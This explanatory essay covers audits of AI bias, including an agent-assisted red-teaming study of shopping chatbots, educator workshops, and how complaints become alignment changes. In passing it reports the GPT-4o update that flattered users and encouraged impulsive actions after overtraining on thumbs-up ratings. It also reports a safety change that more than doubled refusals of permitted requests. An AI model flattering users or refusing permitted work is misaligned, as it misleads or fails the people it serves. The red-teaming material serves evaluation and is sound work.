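Vipera is for larger collections of pictures. It organises their contents in a scene graph, a diagram that links objects to their attributes, such as a doctor to the doctor's clothing. Charts show how common each attribute is, and a language model suggests further prompts and things to check.

In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) first tried the diagram with five experienced auditors, who usually just looked at the pictures. The auditors found that it worked as a checklist and helped them notice rare objects, but three said a crowded diagram took too long to read. The team then tested the finished system with 24 people who had auditing experience. With both the diagram and the language model's suggestions, participants explored more prompts, pictures and criteria than they did without guidance, and their workload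 was lower on average. Exploring more criteria makes faults easier to find, but people may still report things that aren't faults.

Software that describes pictures can introduce its own errors. One of the five auditors estimated that the tools he had used were right only about 90% of the time. Random mistakes about gender would make a skew look smaller than it is, and could have done so in the Apple Card analysis.

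### AI agents as audit assistants

A study published in September 2026 tested what happens when AI agents help throughout an audit. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a system for auditing shopping assistants, chatbots that recommend products. It has four agents:

- The Scenario Generator suggests messages that might make the assistant fail. For example, a shopper might ask which supplements could replace medication that her mother can't afford.
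- The Detector reads the conversation and flags possible failures, with a category and a risk level.
- The Report Generator drafts a report.
- The Synthesizer groups finished reports for the company's staff by type of attack, failure and product.

Auditors can edit or ignore the suggested messages, and they make the final judgement about each failure and decide what to submit. Unlike Twitter's users in 2020, staff have a record of unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, so they know how often the attempts produced a failure.

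To test the first three agents, the researchers recruited 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each student audited the same kind of shopping assistant for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first, so practice should not favour either version overall. An "attack" here is a message meant to expose a failure.

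| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Mean number of attack strategies per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median report length | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate improved for 30 students and fell for six. The other 35 had no success with either version. The agents also helped individuals try a wider range of strategies, but the group had already covered every type of attack and failure without them.

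The students accepted much of what the agents wrote. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attacks, and in 264 of these cases the student recorded the same category. Students submitted 150 of 160 available report drafts unchanged. One student said that while working with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

However, the students judged only 51 attacks successful, so they must have rejected at least 224 of the 275 flagged attacks. Several complained that the Detector reported too many failures. The students may have kept the Detector's category simply because they saw no reason to change it.

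The higher success rate could mean that students wrote better attacks, noticed more failures or accepted more false alarms. The researchers relied on the students' own verdicts without checking them independently. If the assistant really failed in 10 of every 100 attacks, with or without the agents, students working alone might notice four of these failures. With the Detector, they might notice nine and also accept five false alarms, for a total of 14. This would nearly match the rise in the study even if the attacks had not improved. Experts could separate these explanations by judging the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents.

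More findings also may not mean more independent judgements. If 50 auditors report a failure because the same Detector pointed it out, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had noticed it alone. The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, so they may also have missed the same problems. Auditors could judge more independently by recording a verdict before they see the Detector's.

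The Scenario Generator affected even the attacks that students wrote themselves. In the assisted version, 12.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% without agents. Some students said the suggestions had taught them new tactics, but six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. The assisted version also included the Detector, so the higher figure may partly reflect how students judged the answers.

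The researchers also interviewed four industry practitioners about the results. The practitioners wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix to see whether the attack still worked. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, since a drop in reported failures might come from a better shopping assistant or a worse Detector.

### Projects with teachers and students

Researchers chose the categories or procedures for the tools above. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, instead asked educators in Hawai'i what an auditing tool should do. State schools there must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers already use AI. Twenty-two educators took part in four one-hour workshops at two elementary schools on O'ahu in March 2025. They discussed examples from ChatGPT and Gemini and sketched their own tools.

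Half of them said they had personally come across biased output. The researchers grouped their concerns into five kinds:

- false information, such as a mixture of two traditional stories about Maui
- superficial references to Hawai'i, such as a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a fruit associated with colonisation
- history told from a Western point of view
- pictures that showed only Polynesian children in a classroom, although the islands' population is much more diverse
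- pictures that made Hawaiian culture look like something from the past

The educators wanted tools to trace sources, show which perspectives an answer included or left out, and flag problematic content. Some wanted more than an ordinary citation. A proverb can have several interpretations, so they wanted to know who had taught the person interpreting it. Some also wanted their pupils to flag biased answers as a classroom exercise.

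Participants' local knowledge varied. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some saw no bias in it. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn incorrectly. Participants also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school.

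The researchers had planned to build a general tool but decided that it could misrepresent knowledge that depends on local relationships and trust. Instead, they proposed a design that would let the community keep control of its reports and sources. The workshops show what these educators wanted, but they don't show whether such a tool would work. The educators were all volunteers who taught at elementary schools on one island, so other teachers might have different priorities.

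The educators mostly wanted to decide whether to use a particular lesson plan, or AI at all, rather than to change the company's model. An audit can help with such decisions even if the developer never responds.

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects reports during ordinary use. Users fill in a short form describing a ChatGPT conversation, its purpose and how it went. They also rate their satisfaction and link to the full conversation.

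Over two weeks, 26 students at a US university submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. The average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 conversations (23.1%) failed in some way to do what the student wanted. The most common identified cause was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the request. One student rated a conversation 4 out of 5 after 16 follow-up messages but noted that about 10% of the information was inaccurate, which a company that looked only at ratings would have missed.

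Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. People often write again when the first answer is wrong, so this doesn't mean that asking more questions causes failure. But it suggests that a company should not treat a long conversation as a sign of a satisfied user.

Students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1% is not ChatGPT's failure rate across all their use. The researchers suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations to see how much this selection matters. They acknowledge that they designed the form and failure categories themselves, although they wanted communities to set their own questions.

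### The costs of organising users

The participants who helped design WeAudit showed that structure can both help and limit an audit. Only one of the 11 drew on personal experience before the researchers told them to. Afterwards they found more to say, for example about places they had lived. But two participants looked at only the first few examples of harm and based most of their prompts on them. *WeAudit* reports that another participant feared a list of categories could "stifle their creativity".

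Organised audits can produce clearer evidence about expected harms while making unexpected discoveries less likely. All these tools reduce, to some extent, what Shen and colleagues call organicness. Users found the mistranslated condolences to Lebanon because they needed the sentence, not because an organiser had asked for it. MonitrLLM comes closest to this because people carry on with their own tasks, but its participants were still encouraged to submit a report every day.

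Students in a classroom are easy to recruit and can follow the same procedure, but they may not resemble a product's users. People recruited for their knowledge of a particular harm may be better at recognising it, but a small group then has to do much of the work. Zhao and colleagues warn that auditing should not fall disproportionately on marginalised people. Their proposal would send uncertain cases to more experienced community members, so it would need to limit how much each person reviews.

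Much of this work is unpaid or poorly paid. The educators in Hawai'i each received a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop. MonitrLLM's 26 students entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, so at least 20 of them won nothing, and the prizes came to about $1.50 per report. Twitter's bias bounty paid only its prizewinners. Users who complain on their own initiative are not paid, but an organisation that plans an audit can budget for the work it requests. Paying for time is safer than paying for each harm found, which would give people a reason to exaggerate.

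Auditing can also be distressing. IndieLabel's users read toxic comments and often type offensive words to define a topic. Park and colleagues note that auditors may have to invent harmful requests as well as read the answers. The people best able to recognise an insult are often those it targets, so their help is valuable but the task is more painful for them. An AI agent can write the harmful requests, but someone still has to judge the results. Organisers can at least warn participants, let them skip topics without losing pay, and hide pictures until participants choose to see them.

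Audits could keep some spontaneity if users explored a product freely and saved what they found before seeing examples, categories or an agent's suggestions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see the examples either before or after exploring. They should count the distinct harms each group finds as a whole, because ten people who each report three harms may have found anywhere from three to 30 between them.

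## From public criticism to changes in model behaviour

Even a well-organised audit only produces a report, which someone must then use to change the model. This is part of what AI developers call "alignment", the work of making a model behave as people want. A developer can use a public complaint as a test case, the basis for a written rule, a training example, or a reason to drop a feature. Each use preserves only part of what the user said.

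### One complaint, four uses

Suppose a teacher asks an image generator for "a CEO" to illustrate a lesson on careers. She gets four pictures and posts them with the comment "this prompt shows only white men". Most of her pupils are Black girls, and she worries that they will think the job is not for them.

The developer makes a test case by adding "a CEO" to a list of prompts and trying it on every new version of the model. Someone must then decide what to count and which result is good enough. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of this kind for GPT-4o's built-in image generator. OpenAI generated 20 pictures for each prompt, such as "a doctor", and checked whether they included more than one gender. The GPT-4o generator passed on 46% of prompts about individuals, compared with 35% for DALL·E 3. It still produced 20 people of the same gender for more than half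 of these prompts.

A generator passes this test if it draws at least one woman in 20 pictures. But if it draws women 5% of the time, a user who asks for four pictures will see only men 81% of the time, so the teacher could repeat her request after the "fix" and notice no difference. The count also leaves out why she complained and how the pictures portray people.

A written rule covers more requests than a test case. The developer might add "If the user does not specify race or gender, show a range of people" to the instructions for rewriting prompts. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses written rules to train language models. The model compares possible responses against a list of principles, called a constitution, and training steers it towards the responses that fit better.

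When developers turn a complaint into a rule, they lose the original prompt, which showed where the problem occurred. The rule may then apply too broadly. For example, a teacher's complaint about one kind of picture could become a rule that also affects pictures of historical figures. The model may also fail to follow the rule. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet investigated how well a model trained with a constitution, a written set of principles, follows each individual principle.

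The developer could instead add varied pictures of CEOs to the training data. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to include more diverse examples in the later stages of training. Another common method, in which people mark one output as better than another, works poorly for this complaint because the teacher objected to the set of pictures, and no single picture of a white man is wrong. If the developer marks each one as bad, the model may learn to avoid white CEOs altogether, even when a user asks for one.

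A company can drop the feature quickly because it doesn't have to decide what the pictures should show. But the company learns nothing about what the teacher wanted, and people with harmless requests lose the feature too. For example, when Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, nobody could use it to make a picture of someone walking a dog.

### What a complaint leaves open

The teacher said what was wrong with the pictures, but not which pictures would have been right. Suppose women hold 10% of CEO posts in her country. The developer could choose any of these targets:

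| Target | Share of women | Chance that four pictures show only men |
|---|---|---|
| Match the country's CEOs | 10% | 66% |
| Match the country's population | 50% | 6% |
| Include a woman in every set of four | At least 25% | 0% |

The most accurate target would still give most users the result the teacher complained about. The other two would overstate the share of women in the job. For race, the developer also has to decide whether to use the population of one country or of the world.

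OpenAI wrote that its measurements do not imply a single "correct" balance, and that it wants the pictures to eventually reflect each user's location. Using location would determine which population the pictures should resemble, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether they should reproduce that population's inequalities.

Developers also can't tell from the complaint which prompts should produce demographically varied pictures. Most people would want variety for "a doctor" and not for "the Founding Fathers", but they might disagree about "a Victorian factory owner" or "the board of a Japanese bank". Developers can at least test both kinds of clear case. OpenAI did this in 2025 by adding prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected no demographic variety. GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected people 97% of the time and DALL·E 3's 92%. These prompts all had a clear answer,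 so developers can't learn much from the scores about the disputed cases.

Users can sometimes decide what a better output would be. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) examines people who tried to correct biased statements by AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The person who objects to a statement can also judge whether the correction worked. Some users left the settings alone because changing them would have disrupted the experience. Correction by individual users works less well for a default that millions of people share, since a change that suits one person affects the output for everyone.

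### Did fixing one complaint cause the next?

Some parts of the common account of the Gemini affair are much better supported than others. In this account, critics objected to stereotyped pictures, developers responded by diversifying the people shown, and a rule that ignored context then produced images of Black Founding Fathers.

In July 2022 OpenAI wrote that biased images flagged by early users of DALL·E 2 had "helped inform and evaluate" its diversity technique. But OpenAI had asked those users to flag problematic pictures, so this was not simply a response to public criticism. The company also knew about the bias already. *No quick fix*, a news report reposted by America's Black Holocaust Museum, notes that OpenAI had published a document on the model's risks before users alleged bias. OpenAI's examples included the prompts "a builder", which produced only men, and "a flight attendant",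 which produced only women.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI acted on its own analysis of more than 100,000 requests from a trial. Users' criticism probably added pressure and examples, but OpenAI might have diversified its pictures without it.

Google's reasons are less clear. Raghavan wrote that Google wanted to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He also mentioned "traps" that earlier image generators had fallen into, but his examples were violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google's staff had very likely heard the criticism of stereotypes by 2024, but Raghavan did not give it as a reason.

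The claim that the remedy caused the opposite fault is the best supported, because Google admitted that its tuning had failed to allow for exceptions. OpenAI measured similar side effects. The training-data filter that left DALL·E 2 drawing fewer women was meant partly to protect them, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. In tests of GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI found that letting the chat model refuse requests reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

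Unlike Google's attempt to diversify generated images, which was too strong for historical requests, OpenAI's was too weak for many ordinary ones. DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts to add variety, yet in OpenAI's 2025 test 90% of the individuals it drew were white and 86% were male. The figures for GPT-4o were lower, at 67% and 79%.

The Gemini affair may in turn have led OpenAI to test the prompt "the founding fathers". The choice of prompt makes this likely, but OpenAI does not mention Gemini.

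### Whose complaints count

A team with limited time has to decide which complaint to deal with first. Suppose an image generator has a million users and two known faults. The prompt "a CEO" produces only white men, and the prompt "a person in a wheelchair" always produces a beggar. The company counts the complaints and asks a random sample of users, including enough wheelchair users, to rate the harm of each fault from 0 to 10.

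| | CEOs | People in wheelchairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 5,000 | 100 |
| Users in the affected group | 700,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean harm rating in the affected group | 3 | 9 |
| Mean harm rating among everyone else | 1 | 2 |
| Mean harm rating among all users | 2.4 | 2.1 |

If the company ranks the faults by number of complaints, it will fix the pictures of CEOs first, because they drew 50 times as many complaints as the pictures of people in wheelchairs. Ranking by severity for the affected group would put the wheelchair pictures first. If all the complaints came from the affected groups, wheelchair users were slightly more likely to complain (1% against 0.7%), but there are far fewer of them.

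Averaging everyone's ratings would favour the CEOs again, because the 990,000 other users far outnumber the wheelchair users. The practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about majority votes.

The affected users' ratings of harm total 2.1 million points for the CEOs and 90,000 for the wheelchair pictures. These totals don't settle which to fix first either, because the company may believe that a grave insult to a few people can matter more than a mild one to many. One compromise is to immediately fix anything the affected group rates above 7, then rank the remaining faults by how many people they affect.

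The company should recruit the raters, because otherwise anyone who knew the rule could rate their own complaint a 10. It also shouldn't guess the ratings from demographic categories, since race was not a reliable guide in Kingsley and colleagues' study.

### Asking a sample of the public

A developer can choose people and ask for their views instead of waiting for complaints. Two projects did this on a similar scale. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company collected public input on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* gives the exact size of OpenAI's data.

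| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI | 1,012 people living in 19 countries who could read English |
| Task | Vote on short statements about how AI should behave, and add new ones | Rank four responses to a prompt and explain the ranking |
| Data | 1,127 submitted statements (275 after moderation) and 38,252 votes | 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts |
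| Use | A constitution for training an experimental model | Proposals for changing the Model Spec |

Huang and colleagues grouped participants by how they voted, which produced two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.59. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement in this example would be excluded even though most participants agreed with it.

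The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and maths, but the one with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because participants had asked for an AI that adapts to disabled people. Sampling the public can thus bring up needs that the developer's own list does not cover. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

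*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because a large opinion group can block a statement, but it gives little protection to a small minority within an opinion group. If 20 disabled people in an opinion group of 400 reject a statement that everyone else supports, the score is still 0.95.

Voting on general statements also doesn't settle what unbiased output would look like when a complaint leaves that open. One principle in the public constitution is that responses should be "as unbiased and objective as possible". Both the teacher who objected to the all-male CEOs and a critic of Gemini's Black Founding Fathers could cite it.

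OpenAI asked participants to rank specific responses, then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

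OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not report a fault that nobody at the company had thought of. Each prompt also received only about 17 evaluations. If OpenAI assigned prompts at random, there was a 71% chance that nobody from a group making up 2% of participants would see a given prompt. Public criticism is better at finding such faults because a single affected user can report one, but a sample gives a better estimate of how common a view is because it includes people who would never post a complaint.

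### When ratings and complaints disagree

Companies also train models on ratings from paid workers or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings are plentiful, but Ojewale and colleagues point out that a rater can prefer a response that is no use to the person who needed it. Rating pictures one at a time also can't reveal a skew across many pictures.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o drew public criticism despite good ratings from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users who tried it before the full release had rated it well. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to overtraining on users' thumbs-up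 and thumbs-down clicks.

After users complained, OpenAI withdrew the update and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training methods and system prompts. Users may enjoy a flattering answer when they read it and recognise the harm only after many such answers, so a rating of a single answer cannot record that harm. The ratings still added information, because complaints alone cannot show how many users liked the update.

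### Using audit findings to test and train models

In February 2025 OpenAI said it planned to expand the set of difficult prompts it uses to test compliance with the Model Spec, especially with "cases uncovered through real-world use". For GPT-4o's image generator, it converted thousands of outside testers' conversations into automated tests. This shows that findings can be turned into test cases on a large scale, but OpenAI had selected and vetted those testers.

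Two studies from 2026 come closer to using what ordinary people report. Ojewale and colleagues' MonitrLLM project used students' reports to evaluate ChatGPT. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues asked people what they valued in responses to contested prompts and turned their answers into scoring criteria. The criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to create them, and revealed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. They also preserve people's reasons, which a test case for "a CEO" would not record.

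Neither study trained a model on users' audit findings, so neither can show whether such training fixes a fault or moves it elsewhere. *CoVal* also uses prompts that researchers supplied, whereas an everyday audit starts with something a user came across.

### Objections to relying on public criticism

An organised campaign can flood a company with complaints. The company can limit the effect by counting each reproducible fault once, however many people report it, and by asking a separate sample of people how serious it is. It shouldn't reject a complaint because it comes from a campaign, since many of Gemini's critics had political motives and were still right about the pictures. A campaign that reports only real faults can still influence which ones the company investigates, so staff also need to test areas that nobody is campaigning about.

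Developers may also fix only the publicized example. The prompt "a CEO" might then produce a varied set of people while "a company founder" still produces only men. To check for this, testers can keep a list of related prompts hidden from the developers, including some for which variety would be wrong.

Outsiders have little evidence to work with if companies stop publishing such results, as OpenAI did in its 2026 system cards for image models. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* reports an informal test from April 2026 in which "doctor" and "CEO" each produced a picture of a white man. One picture of each cannot show how often this happens, and the result would be unsurprising given GPT-4o's figures from 2025.

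The remaining objection is that companies leave the public to do work they should do themselves. Users find faults without pay, often after the product has harmed someone. Companies can reply that no team can foresee every use. That defence applies to the mistranslated condolences to Lebanon, but not to faults a company already knows about. Before users complained, OpenAI had documented that DALL·E 2 produced all-male builders and all-female flight attendants, so it did not need their complaints to start looking for a remedy.
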